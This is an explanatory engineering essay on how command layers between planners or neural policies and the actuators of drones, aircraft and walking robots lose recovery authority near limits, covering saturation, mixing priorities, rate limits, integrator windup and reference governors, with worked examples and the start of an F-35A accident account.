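# How command layers between goals and actuators fail near operating limits, in conventional and learned controllers

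## What a command layer does, and where learning enters

The control software of a drone, an airliner or a walking robot is usually built in layers. A pilot, a planning program or a neural network decides what the machine should do next and sends a command, such as a speed, a turn rate or an amount of thrust. The command layer is the controller that converts this command into signals for motors, joints or control surfaces. Most of the time, the conversion works well enough that the sender can ignore it. But it can fail near an operating limit, the edge of what the machine's motion or its motors allow, and then a command to level the wings or regain balance does not work. Conventional flight control has a long history of such failures. Engineers now put neural networks above the command layer, in its place, or both, and it is much less clear how far the lessons from conventional flight control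 apply to these systems.

### From a goal to four motor signals

A person can tell a quadrotor, a drone with four upward-pointing propellers on a rigid frame, to move two metres to the right without thinking about how it does so. The drone cannot push itself sideways, so it has to lean right to point part of its thrust in that direction. To lean, it briefly runs the left propellers faster than the right ones. Then it has to lean left to stop.

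PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, uses a chain of controllers described in its *Controller Diagrams*. A position controller multiplies the remaining distance by a constant and outputs a desired velocity, up to a fixed maximum. A velocity controller compares that with the measured velocity and outputs a desired acceleration. A geometric calculation then converts the acceleration into a total thrust and a tilt. Thrust is limited at this stage, and PX4 allocates it to the vertical part first. If the motors can produce at most T_max and staying up takes T_z, the sideways part gets no more than √(T_max² − T_z²). A drone that needs 60% of its maximum thrust to hold height can use up to 80% to move sideways, while one that needs 95%, perhaps because it carries a heavy load, can use only about 31%.

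The tilt goes to an attitude controller, which outputs body rates, meaning how fast the frame should rotate about its roll, pitch and yaw axes. A rate controller compares these with the gyroscope's readings and outputs three torques. The last step, called control allocation (or mixing, on drones), divides the total thrust and three torques among the four motors. To roll right, the mixer adds power on the left and takes the same amount off on the right.

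Most stages in this chain work by feedback. The controller measures what the machine is doing, subtracts that from what it should be doing, corrects in proportion, and repeats. The loops are nested, with the rate loop innermost. The inner loops must be fast because an error in rotation grows into a dangerous tilt within a fraction of a second, whereas an error in position can be corrected more slowly. For robot arms that work beside people, *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) gives 100 to 1,000 cycles per second as typical for the low-level loop, which tracks the motion planned by the upper layer without replanning it. Each outer loop depends on the loop inside it to produce roughly the commanded result, and soon. That is a reasonable assumption in the middle of the operating range, but a doubtful one when a motor is already at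 full power.

A motor has a top speed, needs time to change speed, and on most drones cannot run backwards. These are the actuator limits. Any recovery aims to reach a safe state, one the machine can hold without harm, such as a level hover for the quadrotor, level flight for an aeroplane, or balanced standing for a humanoid robot.

### Why engineers use the layers

A short command is easier to choose than a full set of actuator signals. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, Li (2026) studies walking controllers that take only three numbers as a command: forward speed, sideways speed and turn rate. These controllers handle every leg joint and every contact with the ground. Layers can also run at different rates. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network picks a target pose for a robot's hand ten times a second, and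 a conventional controller updates the joint torques 500 times a second, or fifty times per command.

A command layer also lets the controllers above or below it be reused. PX4 keeps mixing separate from the controllers above it, so the core controllers need no special treatment for each airframe. According to PX4's *Control Allocation (Mixing)*, this "greatly improves reusability". The humanoid controller in *HANDOFF* (2026) can be reused with different planners, because any planner that outputs its ten-number command can drive it.

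The remaining reason concerns learning, and explaining it requires two terms. A policy is a function from observations to actions, now nearly always a neural network. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to obtain a policy for movement. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its total reward over time. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, for example, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) lowered the reward for each deviation from a reference flight path and gave a crash a reward of minus 500. Such trial and error destroys hardware, so they trained entirely in simulation, as most such projects do.

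Simulated motors, air and delays never quite match the real ones. An inner loop hides part of the mismatch because it measures the actual rotation and corrects for a motor that is weaker than the simulated one. Kaufmann and colleagues compared policies that entered the chain at different depths, and those that commanded total thrust and body rates transferred to new dynamics more robustly than those that set each rotor's thrust directly. Policies that commanded velocity also transferred, but they were much less agile. More layers do not always improve transfer. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites work on two-legged walking in which policies that output torques transferred better than policies that output joint positions, although they needed more training data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the trade-off as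 a choice of where feedback happens. A policy that outputs positions leaves the dynamics to the controller below, while one that outputs velocities or torques must do more itself.

A learned controller is also limited by its training, which does not determine how it responds to out-of-distribution commands, those outside the range or combinations it practised on. The practised range can be narrow and uneven across directions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped* (2026), a two-legged robot without sideways hip or ankle joints has a far lower permitted speed sideways than forward.

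### Where the neural network sits

The most conservative arrangement puts a learned policy above a conventional command layer. The drone policies that command thrust and body rates work this way, as does the hand controller that commands ten poses a second. An engineer can tell what the human-designed lower layer will do at a limit, but the policy's training may not have included that limit. The hand controller's developers left torque limits out of the simulation because saturation (an actuator at its maximum, unable to follow a larger request) distorted the relation between action and effect and slowed learning. They switched the limits on only for the real robot, so that is the first place the policy's commands can reach them.

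Alternatively, the learned policy is the command layer, and something conventional directs it. In Li's baseline, for example, a simple formula turns the direction and distance of a goal into a velocity command, which is clipped at a maximum and passed to a walking policy that must not be retrained. *WholeBodyVLA* (2025) notes that most reinforcement-learned whole-body controllers for humanoids take velocity commands. A conventional control loop can still remain below the learned policy. In *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026), the locomotion policy receives a planar velocity, a turn rate and a torso height, and outputs leg joint positions, which ordinary position control then executes. The learned part handles balance, contact and leg coordination, so it matters most in a fall.

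Learned policies can also occupy both levels. On the two-legged robot with the lopsided speed range, one reinforcement-learned policy steers around moving obstacles by sending velocities to another that produces the gait. The more prominent examples have a vision-language-action model on top, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these models usually output hand poses, velocities or waypoints, which a separate controller executes. On humanoids, that controller is increasingly learned too. Perhaps the fullest example is in *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by the robot maker Figure without independent tests. It describes one network that interprets the scene and the instruction, another that outputs joint targets for the whole body 200 times a second, and a third that outputs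 actuator commands 1,000 times a second. Figure says it trained the third network in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and that this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

When both levels are learned, systems differ in whether a person can read the command passed between them. *OpenHLM* (2026) describes Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T N1.6 as outputting 35 numbers per step with plain physical meanings, such as base height and arm position. LeVERB, another system in the survey of vision-language-action models, sends down latent "verbs", vectors that have meaning only in how the two networks use them together. If a robot with readable commands falls, an investigator can at least check whether the upper policy sent the right command, but there is no obvious equivalent check for latent commands.

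### When a correct command does not bring recovery

The central question about all these machines is when a correct command to recover fails to produce recovery, even though the actuators might still have achieved it. Two other kinds of failure look much the same from outside.

One kind of failure is the bad command, where the upper layer requests the wrong thing and the command layer delivers it as requested. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks and failures, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that language-based planners are prone to this because a plan can match the instruction and still violate limits on friction, timing or balance. They add that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another, so nobody can approve a command once for all states.

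The other is the unrecoverable state. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates it with a toy spaceship that can be in five states. In state 5 it has crashed. In state 4 it has not crashed yet, but every available action eventually leads to state 5. From states 1, 2 and 3 it can avoid a crash forever, and these three states form what mathematicians call the viability kernel. But from state 3 it can never get back to 1 or 2. If state 1 is the safe state, a ship in state 3 is therefore unrecoverable, even though it can avoid a crash.

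The failed translation lies between these two, and some notation helps define it. Let R be the recoverable set, which contains all states from which some permitted sequence of actuator signals leads back to a safe state. Let R_L be the states from which some sequence of commands, passed through command layer L, leads back to a safe state. Every signal that L sends could also have been sent to the actuators directly, so R_L lies inside R and can be smaller. In a state that is in R but not in R_L, some permitted actuator signals would lead back to safety, but no sequence of commands can produce them through the layer. A milder case arises inside R_L, when the obvious recovery command fails but an unusual one would have worked. A policy trained with the layer in the loop could in principle discover the unusual command, though a pilot in an emergency probably would not.

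PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)* uses two motors to illustrate mixing on a drone. If the command is 10% power on each motor plus a roll correction of 30%, the left motor should run at 40% and the right one at minus 20%, which is impossible. With the Airmode setting off, PX4 reduces the roll correction until no motor command is negative. The left motor then runs at 20%, the right one stops, and only a third of the correction is applied. At zero throttle, none of it is applied, so a drone that is falling tilted cannot right itself, even though its idle motors could turn it. With Airmode on, PX4 instead raises the total thrust, running the left motor at 60% and the right one at zero, which applies the full correction.

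The sender could fairly be blamed, since the guide says that a minimum thrust is necessary with Airmode off. Whether the command itself was bad therefore depends on what the sender ought to know about the layer. With Airmode on, the drone may keep climbing at zero throttle if badly chosen gains make it oscillate. When the motors cannot satisfy the whole command, some part of it goes unmet, and the designer has chosen which part in advance. Faessler, Falanga and Scaramuzza at the University of Zurich built a mixing scheme that makes this choice by ranking the requests in order of priority, and they report better stability in real flights with saturated motors.

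The same boundary exists in robots whose planner checks its own plans. *Executor-aware Candidate Selection via a Feasibility Certificate* (2026) points out that a planner judges feasibility by its own model of the machine, which may not match what the controller below can carry out under its hard constraints. In some cases the controller could satisfy each constraint alone but not all of them together. A command can sensibly be called correct if it would lead back to a safe state when the machine follows it as closely as its actuators allow. By that test, the order to roll level was correct, and the loss occurred when the order was translated into actuator commands.

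Applying the test requires knowing whether the state was in R, which is hard to determine. Exact methods for computing such sets exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine. The quadrotor model of Kaufmann and colleagues has 17, so a grid with only ten values for each would have 10¹⁷ cells. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, avoid this problem by fixing one trusted recovery controller and calling a state recoverable if switching to that controller provably brings the robot back. They compute a tube of such states around a reference path. Once the robot switches inside the tube, its distance from the path shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), where t is the time since the switch and γ is a rate they establish beforehand. A state inside the tube is recoverable as long as the model's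 assumptions hold. This criterion is stricter than membership in R, because a state outside the tube may also be recoverable, either by another controller or by the same one without a proof that it will succeed.

A flight log that shows the right command followed by a crash is therefore weak evidence of a failed translation, because the machine may already have been unrecoverable when the command arrived. Replaying from the same state with different signals or a different command layer gives much better evidence. Li does something close to this with simulated walking robots, restarting them from the same state to compare the effects of alternative commands. Real hardware can't be reset this way, so an investigator has to estimate those effects from logged or deliberately varied commands.

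## Why a command layer can lose the ability to recover: the control theory

For a machine with one state variable, a few lines of algebra give the recoverable set and show how a command layer loses recoverable states, and how many. Most of the theory in this section predates learned controllers. Some of it applies to any commander, but some depends on properties that a neural network does not have.

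### A layer can only narrow the choice

The command layer can be written as a function u = k(x, c), where x is the state of the machine, c is the command and u is the actuator signal. The layer turns any sequence of commands into a sequence of permitted actuator signals, which a controller with direct access could also send. The set of states recoverable through the layer, R_L, therefore lies inside R, the set recoverable with direct access.

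The argument does not establish how much a layer loses, and the loss can be zero. *Ball on a beam* (2010) states the same relation for a ball balanced on a beam with a limited control signal. The basin of attraction of any feedback rule, meaning the starting states from which the rule reaches its target, lies inside the set of states from which some signal within the limit reaches that target. For a straight beam, the paper presents a rule whose basin fills that set.

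A simpler machine makes the quantities visible. Let dx/dt = x + u, with |u| at most 1 and x = 0 as the safe state. One can think of x as the tilt of something that topples, since without control it grows by a factor of 2.72 every second. The solution is

x(t) = e^t · [x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−s) u(s) ds].

Recovery means bringing the bracket to zero. A push s seconds from now is weighted by e^(−s), so a push one second late has 37% of the effect of the same push now. Full effort in one direction forever adds up to exactly 1, so the machine can recover when |x| is below 1.

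Instability limits the set of states from which a system can recover. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) quotes the general theorem that only the unstable part of a linear system bounds this set. A linear system that settles without help can return from any state given enough time, although an aircraft near the ground may not have enough. In *Stability boundaries for aircraft with unstable lateral-directional dynamics and control saturation*, Shrivastava and Stengel studied an aircraft whose vertical fin was too small to make it stable on its own, and found that the limits on aileron and rudder deflection bound its region of stable operation.

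A good reply to the subset argument is that a layer can shrink the set of recoverable states and still help a real commander recover from more of them. R contains the states from which some signal works, but no real commander finds that signal every time. Suppose a pilot of the toppling machine needs one second to react, and the actuator stays at zero in the meantime. With direct control, this pilot recovers only when |x| is below 0.37. Now add a layer that sends u = −2x + c and caps |u| at 0.8. With no command (c = 0), the layer brings the machine back from any |x| below 0.8. The layer has lowered the theoretical limit on |x| from 1 to 0.8, but it has more than doubled the limit for this pilot.

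Stein (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, uses a broomstick to argue for such a layer. A person can balance a long stick on a hand, but not a very short one. If all the mass is at the top, a small tilt grows at a rate of √(g/L) per second, where g is gravity and L the length. The tilt doubles in about 0.22 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.07 seconds for a ten-centimetre one. Stein assumes that people can control the stick effectively up to about 2 cycles per second. He uses the Bode integral, a conservation law for linear feedback, to show that the loop's sensitivity to disturbances grows exponentially with the ratio of the growth rate to that bandwidth. The sensitivity rises steeply for sticks shorter than about 45 centimetres. Some unstable aeroplanes also diverge too fast for a pilot to control, even with direct access to the control surfaces. A neural network that sends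 ten commands a second would have much the same difficulty with the ten-centimetre stick, because the tilt grows almost threefold between commands.

The subset argument thus puts an upper limit on what any commander can achieve, but it usually takes an experiment to determine whether a particular commander does better with or without the layer.

### Authority held back, and authority already spent

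Control authority is the force or moment that the actuators can still produce in the needed direction. A command layer can prevent recovery by holding back some of this authority, using it for something else, delivering it too late, applying it through a wrong mapping, or having no command for the recovery action. All five look the same in a flight log, where a reasonable command is followed by too little response.

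Holding back is the easiest failure to calculate. If the layer caps |u| at 0.8, the toppling machine cannot recover from x = 0.9. With full authority, x would fall at first by 0.1 per second and reach zero after 2.3 seconds. With the cap, x rises instead and passes 1 after 0.69 seconds, after which removing the cap does not help.

Engineers limit a drone's commanded thrust to leave room for attitude corrections, but the limit also makes some usable thrust unavailable. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) describes this problem on a 38-gram drone, where changing settings alone raised the highest thrust command from 0.732 to 0.916 newtons.

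Weak corrections have a similar effect to a cap. Braslavsky and Middleton, in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, observe that earlier work often recommended low-gain feedback, meaning weak corrections, to avoid saturation. They find this useful for stable machines and troublesome for unstable ones. For the toppling machine with u = −Kx, the actuator stays within its limit over the whole recoverable set only if K is at most 1, and then x never shrinks. With K = 2, the actuator saturates in the outer half of the set, where |x| exceeds 0.5, yet the machine recovers from every |x| below 1. Saturation alone is therefore not a failure, and a controller of this form must saturate in part of the recoverable set to recover from all of it.

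Recovery becomes harder when other demands use up the actuator's range. If a steady load adds 0.6 to dx/dt, holding still at x = 0 takes u = −0.6, and the machine can recover from positive x only below 0.4. A hovering drone's weight is such a load. The simulation study *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) includes a degraded case in which maximum thrust falls from 2.60 to about 1.10 times the drone's weight, so that hovering takes 95% of the highest rotor speed. The healthy drone can lean about 67 degrees without losing height, but the degraded one can lean only about 24. At that angle every motor runs at full speed, so the drone can turn itself upright only by slowing some of them down.

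Thrust and turning moment come from the same motors, so the mixer has to divide the motors' limited output between them. In a drone with two motors, the sum of their outputs lifts the drone and the difference turns it. If each motor has a limit of 1.0, the mixer may still compute 1.1 for the left one and 0.7 for the right.

| Rule | Left | Right | Sum (thrust) | Difference (turning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
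| Requested | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Clip each motor at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Subtract 0.1 from both | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Keep the sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Clipping removes a quarter of the turning moment, although it looks like the neutral choice. Subtracting the excess from every motor, a rule called desaturation, preserves the turning moment but reduces thrust by 0.2. Keeping the thrust halves the turning moment. No setting of the two motors gives both the full thrust and the full turning moment, so the designer has to choose which takes priority, as with PX4's Airmode.

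The firmware on the small drone used by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues finds the largest amount by which any motor request exceeds the limit and subtracts it from all four requests. They note that this does not preserve the turning moment exactly, because force is not proportional to the motor signal. If thrust grows with the square of the numbers in the table, subtraction reduces the turning moment from 0.72 to 0.64. The rule also fails when the weaker motor's request is smaller than the amount subtracted. Requests of 1.3 and 0.2 would become 1.0 and an impossible −0.1.

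The most common desaturation algorithms favour pitch and roll, according to *Full-Envelope Flight Control for Compound Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (2023). That makes sense for a drone, because full thrust at a steep tilt mostly pushes it sideways. *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control for Quadrotor Agile* (2021) notes that without such priorities, an excessive thrust command can saturate all the motors and disable attitude control. The paper's mixer solves a small optimisation problem that weights pitch and roll more heavily. The weights change the result only when the motors cannot deliver the whole command. Very close to the ground, this priority could be wrong, because to level the aircraft, the mixer may give up thrust needed to stop the descent.

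*Incremental Control and Guidance of Hybrid Aircraft Applied to a Tailsitter UAV* (2018) reports flight tests of such a priority on a tail-sitter, an aircraft that takes off upright and tips forward to cruise. The aircraft tends to pitch down, and its flaps can stay saturated for several seconds while it pitches up. The same flaps control yaw, so yaw control deteriorated when pitch had priority. The yaw angle sometimes oscillated, although it did not become unstable, but the aircraft could fly at higher angles of attack.

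A drone can also run out of control authority at its motors' lower thrust limit. In *On executing aggressive quadrotor attitude tracking maneuvers under actuator constraints*, Ramp and Papadopoulos (2018) found in simulation that large changes of attitude can require negative thrust from some propellers, even when the manoeuvre is slow. They also point out that most published stability proofs for drone controllers assume that the motors deliver whatever the controller computes. These proofs no longer apply once a motor saturates.

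### Authority that arrives late

A rate limit is the greatest speed at which an actuator can change its output. Start the toppling machine at x = 0.5, well inside the recoverable set, with the actuator at u = +1 because of an earlier command. The recovery command is u = −1, and the actuator moves at most 2 units per second, so it needs one second to get there. In the meantime u = 1 − 2t, which gives

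x(t) = 1 + 2t − 0.5e^t.

x passes 1 after 0.36 seconds, when u is about +0.29 and the actuator is still pushing the wrong way. After one second, x is about 1.64 and still growing, even though the actuator is now at full effort in the right direction.

The machine could not recover from the starting point, even though x was only 0.5, because a rate limit makes the actuator's position part of the state. The machine can recover from u = +1 only if x is below about 0.26, and from u = 0 only if x is below 0.79. Recovery from the original starting point would have required an actuator rate of about 3.3 units per second.

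The result counts as a failed translation only if the rate limit comes from the software. If it comes from the hydraulics or the motor, direct access to the actuator would not have helped, and the state was outside R when the command arrived. In that case, whichever controller drove the actuator to +1 had already made the mistake.

Integrator windup also delays the return of control. Many command layers add up the tracking error over time and correct in proportion to the sum, which removes the small permanent error that a steady load would otherwise cause. While the actuator is saturated, the sum keeps growing but cannot increase the actuator's output. Suppose a pilot commands a roll rate of 40 degrees per second and the ailerons, at their limit, deliver 30. Every second adds 10 degrees to the stored error. When the pilot commands zero after three seconds, the aircraft keeps rolling at nearly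 the full rate for about a second while the layer cancels the 30 degrees of stored error.

A layer with an integrator is a function k(x, z, c), where z is the integrator's stored value. The subset argument still holds, but R_L now depends on z. Two aircraft in the same state x, with the same command c, can respond differently because of what happened a few seconds earlier. An investigator whose log contains only x and c cannot distinguish the two cases.

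Lavretsky (2025), in *Servo-Controllers with Operational Constraints*, shows integrator windup in a linear simulation of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet. Aileron deflection is limited to 4 degrees, and the roll commands are 40 degrees per second in alternating directions. The standard controller responds with a very large delay because its integrator winds up while the ailerons are saturated. Lavretsky calls this performance clearly unacceptable.

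Lavretsky's remedy is a form of anti-windup, a class of methods that stop the stored error from growing during saturation. The integrator normally adds up the difference between the actual output and the command. Lavretsky adds a correction v to that difference, in effect replacing the command with one the aircraft can achieve. The correction is zero until the actuator signal u approaches its limit u_max too quickly. From then on, it slows the approach according to du/dt = α(u_max − u), where the designer chooses α. This condition comes from control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a boundary by limiting how fast it may approach that boundary. In the simulation, the controller with this correction follows a reduced roll command with no apparent delay.

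Menner and Lavretsky (2025), in *Robust Linear Design for Flight Control Systems with Operational Constraints*, test an extended version on coordinated turns with the same aircraft model. The roll command alternates between 15 and −15 degrees per second, with pauses at zero. The ailerons may deflect up to 3 degrees and the rudder up to 2, and the sideslip angle should stay within half a degree. Without limits in the software, the controller exceeds the aileron, rudder and sideslip limits, but not the commanded roll rate. Hard clipping of the two surface commands keeps the surfaces within their limits, but sideslip still exceeds its limit, the integrator winds up, and the yaw rate oscillates heavily. With the augmentation, every limit holds, but the aircraft does not reach the commanded roll rate, which the limited ailerons could not have delivered within those constraints.

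Stability margins measure how far the loop's gain or timing can be off before the loop becomes unstable. With no limit active, the computed phase margin is 57 degrees. Under hard clipping, it drops to 29 degrees when the rudder saturates and to zero when the ailerons saturate. A clipped surface no longer responds to errors, so its feedback loop is open for as long as the clipping lasts. With the augmentation, the margin stays at about 57 degrees in all three cases.

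The difference is striking, but the comparison somewhat favours the new method. The baseline uses clipping with no anti-windup, although both papers acknowledge that engineers commonly add some. Menner and Lavretsky calculate the margins for each set of active limits as if that set stayed fixed, but in a real manoeuvre the limits switch on and off. The simulated aircraft is also stable without its controller, so windup causes delay but, in the linear model, does not make any state unrecoverable.

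Anti-windup helps less on an unstable machine. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (2005) found that, for unstable systems whose actuator has both a position limit and a rate limit, the standard technique did not enlarge the very small region from which the controller recovers. They propose a different design that switches to an overriding controller. Softening the approach to the limit can even do harm if α is low. When the toppling machine starts again from x = 0.5 and u = +1, this condition makes an otherwise instant actuator move gradually to −1, and the machine recovers only if α is above 3. Menner and Lavretsky used 80 for the ailerons and 8 for the rudder, but a value that only makes a stable aircraft feel sluggish could leave an unstable one unable to recover.

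### A wrong mapping, or no command for the action

A layer can have full authority available at once and still apply it wrongly. Many layers use a model to calculate which actuator signal would produce the commanded motion, then send that signal. For the toppling machine, a layer that receives a desired rate of change c sends u = c − x. If the actuator has lost half its effect, the true motion is dx/dt = x + 0.5u. When a commander that wants x to decay sends c = −x, the layer sends u = −2x, so the two terms cancel and x does not change. The damaged machine could still recover from any |x| below 0.5, and a commander that sent c = −3x would succeed because the larger command would compensate for the layer's error. However, c is defined as the desired rate of change, and that definition gives no reason to triple it.

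*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an aircraft with a layer of this type and a model that does not quite match the aircraft. The aircraft follows bank and yaw-rate references satisfactorily but pitch references poorly, and it exceeds its bank limit. The command that led there was itself unsafe, so both the command and its translation contributed to the failure.

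The mapping can also fail because it is right for a situation other than the current one. Aircraft that take off vertically and cruise on wings often have both lifting rotors and control surfaces. *Full-Envelope Flight Control* describes a blending number λ for such an aircraft. At λ = 0 the rotors produce all the turning moment, and at λ = 1 the control surfaces do. Control surfaces need airflow, so an aircraft with λ = 1 at low speed would send its whole recovery command to surfaces that can hardly produce a moment, and none to the rotors that could have turned it. Pilots can face the same problem with an airliner's different flight modes, because the same stick movement can command a rate of rotation in one mode and a surface deflection in another.

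The last mechanism is a set of commands that leaves out the recovery action. Raising a cap restores the large command values it excluded, but if the set is too small, no value of any command will produce the missing action. Li's walking robots, for example, take only velocity commands. If one of them could recover only by throwing an arm out or sitting down, its commander could not request either action, and only the walking controller could initiate it. The loss is smaller when there are as many commands as actuators. The commander of a four-motor drone can set total thrust and three body rates, so away from the limits it can still produce almost any combination of motor thrusts.

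A small set of commands can still be the right design. A walking policy that handles falls by itself may recover more often than a planner could by commanding joints. But if the command layer responds wrongly, the planner cannot correct it.

### Reference governors

A reference governor changes the command before it reaches the layer, instead of changing the layer itself as anti-windup does. An early example is *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988), which added a filter to the reference of an unstable system. The filter was designed so that the controller worked exactly as before for small references.

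The standard modern version works in steps. At step k the commander wants reference r_k, and the governor last sent g_(k−1). It sends

g_k = g_(k−1) + κ(r_k − g_(k−1)),

where κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which a model predicts no violated limit if g_k stays constant from then on. With κ = 1 the command passes unchanged, and with κ = 0 the governor repeats its last reference.

A layer on the toppling machine sends u = −2x + g, so x settles at g. The machine is at rest with x = g = 0.6 when a new command of −0.6 arrives. Passing it on unchanged would require u = −1.8. The governor instead sends 0.2, the lowest reference that keeps u at or above −1, so κ is one third. As x falls, the governor can lower the reference further, and by x = 0.2 it can pass on the full command.

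The governor is guaranteed an admissible choice if its last reference was safe to hold forever, because it can always repeat that reference. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) extends this guarantee to systems with disturbances, proving that limits hold at every step if the first reference and the estimated state were admissible together. The guarantee also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014) assumes that the layer already stabilises the machine and that every constant reference leads to its own stable resting state. That resting state must also satisfy the limits. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) imposes this condition separately from safety on the way there.

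The condition on the starting point causes problems for recovery. Suppose a gust pushes the machine from x = 0.6 to 0.9 while g is 0.6. Holding g now requires u = −1.2, and moving it towards the commander's −0.6 requires an even larger input, so no κ between 0 and 1 is admissible. A reference of 0.8 would be admissible, but it lies in the opposite direction from the command. The governor's guarantee therefore no longer holds, even though the machine is still recoverable and simple clipping at −1 would bring it back. A governor is better at keeping a machine from reaching the edge than at bringing it back after a disturbance has pushed it there.

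The governor in *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) changes the controller's internal state as well as its reference. It could in principle clear a wound-up integrator at the moment of recovery, which changing the reference alone cannot do immediately.

### When the commander or the layer is a neural network

The subset argument applies unchanged to learned systems because it does not depend on how k or the commander was produced. The same arithmetic of limits applies too. A neural network above a layer that caps u at 0.8 cannot recover the toppling machine from x = 0.9, however well it is trained, and no policy can get both the sum and the difference from two motors that cannot deliver both. Training may help the policy find the unusual commands that work inside R_L, such as the tripled command to the damaged actuator, but it cannot make recovery possible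 from states outside R_L.

The governor's guarantee also holds when the commands come from a learned policy, as long as the loop below is conventional and the governor's model of that loop is correct. The *Explicit Reference Governor* paper makes no assumption about where the desired reference comes from and treats it as unknown in advance. A safety filter, by contrast, normally sits after the controller and alters its actions, as *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) explains. When a policy sends commands to a command layer, the governor fits naturally between the two.

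But the guarantee covers only the limits, not whether the commander achieves its goal. The convergence result in the *Chance-Constrained* paper applies to constant commands, and a policy that updates its command many times a second may never hold one constant. The policy also closes its own feedback loop around the governor. If it was trained without the governor, it learned the responses of a different system, and the proof does not establish whether the combined system is stable.

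Fewer of the classical conditions can be assumed when the layer contains a neural network. There is usually no proof that a walking policy has a stable response to each constant command, and there is little reason to expect one for commands outside its training distribution. The classical conditions also assume that the system settles to a resting state, but a walking policy's normal motion is a repeating gait, so the conditions would need restating even for a policy that never fell.

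A governor can also lose its safe fallback when its prediction model changes. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, study a governor whose model is updated from measurements during operation. A reference that was safe under the last model may be unsafe under the new one, so holding it is no longer a reliable fallback. Their model is linear and not a neural network, but the same problem applies to any model that learns as it runs. Their governor searches all references within a range instead of only those between the old reference and the command. If none is admissible, it picks the one with the smallest predicted violation. This wider search would have found the reference of 0.8 after the gust. They tested the governor in three simulated systems and state that they offer no guarantee of constraint satisfaction or stability.

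Ayubirad and Ossareh (2025), in *A Neural Network-based Multi-timestep Command Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Constraints*, trained a neural network to imitate a command governor that was too slow to compute online. Training errors may make the network's output violate the constraints, so a conventional step then adjusts it using calculated sensitivities.

Stability margins depend on linearity. Menner and Lavretsky's controller is linear between switches, and with four limited quantities it has at most 16 combinations of active and inactive limits to check. A neural network built from units that switch on and off is also piecewise linear, but a few hundred such units allow too many combinations to check. Engineers can still calculate margins around one operating point, but these are of limited use near the edge of the recoverable set, where the state is moving away from that point quickly.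 Stein's sensitivity bound also applies only to linear loops, although the hardware limits behind it remain when the loop is nonlinear.

Anti-windup requires knowing where the stored error is. Lavretsky's correction works because z is an explicit variable with a known effect on u. When a learned policy sends commands to a conventional layer, that layer still has its integrator, which can still wind up and can still be corrected with the known remedies. For example, the firmware below the policy of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues limits how much error its integrators can store, but its anti-windup does not account for what the mixer cut. A policy that sees only the current state has no integrator, but one with memory may well have learned something equivalent, spread over hundreds of internal numbers, and an engineer would not know which of them to reset. If training included saturation, the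 policy may have learned to handle it without an anti-windup correction. The theory does not show whether it has, and the only way to find out is to drive the actuators to their limits and measure how long the policy takes to respond to a reversed command.

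## What accident investigations of aircraft and spacecraft found

In several accidents, a pilot or an onboard computer commanded a reasonable motion and the vehicle moved differently. Investigators had flight recordings, wreckage and often a surviving pilot, so they could sometimes trace the failure to one part of the command layer. None of these layers contained a neural network. The failures match the mechanisms from control theory quite closely, but they usually occurred only after other things had gone wrong.

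### Three F-35A fighters

The F-35A is a fly-by-wire fighter, so no cable or rod connects the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. Flight computers use a control law to calculate the surface movements from stick inputs and sensor readings. The control law differs between ordinary flight, the landing approach and rolling on the ground. The horizontal stabilisers, two moving surfaces at the tail, pitch the nose up or down.

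*Eglin F-35 Crash Blamed on Landing Speed*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that on 19 May 2020 a pilot landed an F-35 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with an automatic speed hold set to 202 knots, about 50 knots too fast. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing at the same angle to the air produces about 77% more lift at 202 knots than at 152. The jet therefore came in with its nose too low and bounced.

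According to the accident board, the pilot's stick movements soon became out of phase with the pitching of the aircraft. He then pulled the stick back, held it there for three seconds, and selected full afterburner to fly away, but the stabilisers stayed fully deflected nose-down. He felt that the aircraft was not responding to him, and he ejected with serious but survivable injuries.

A bounce is difficult for any control law with separate modes for air and ground, because the right response to the stick depends on whether the wheels carry weight, and that can change several times within seconds. Software that switches modes often resets some stored values to keep the control surfaces from moving suddenly. The board reported that a reset weakened the pilot's input, and it attributed the conflict between stick and tail to a "previously undiscovered anomaly" in the control logic.

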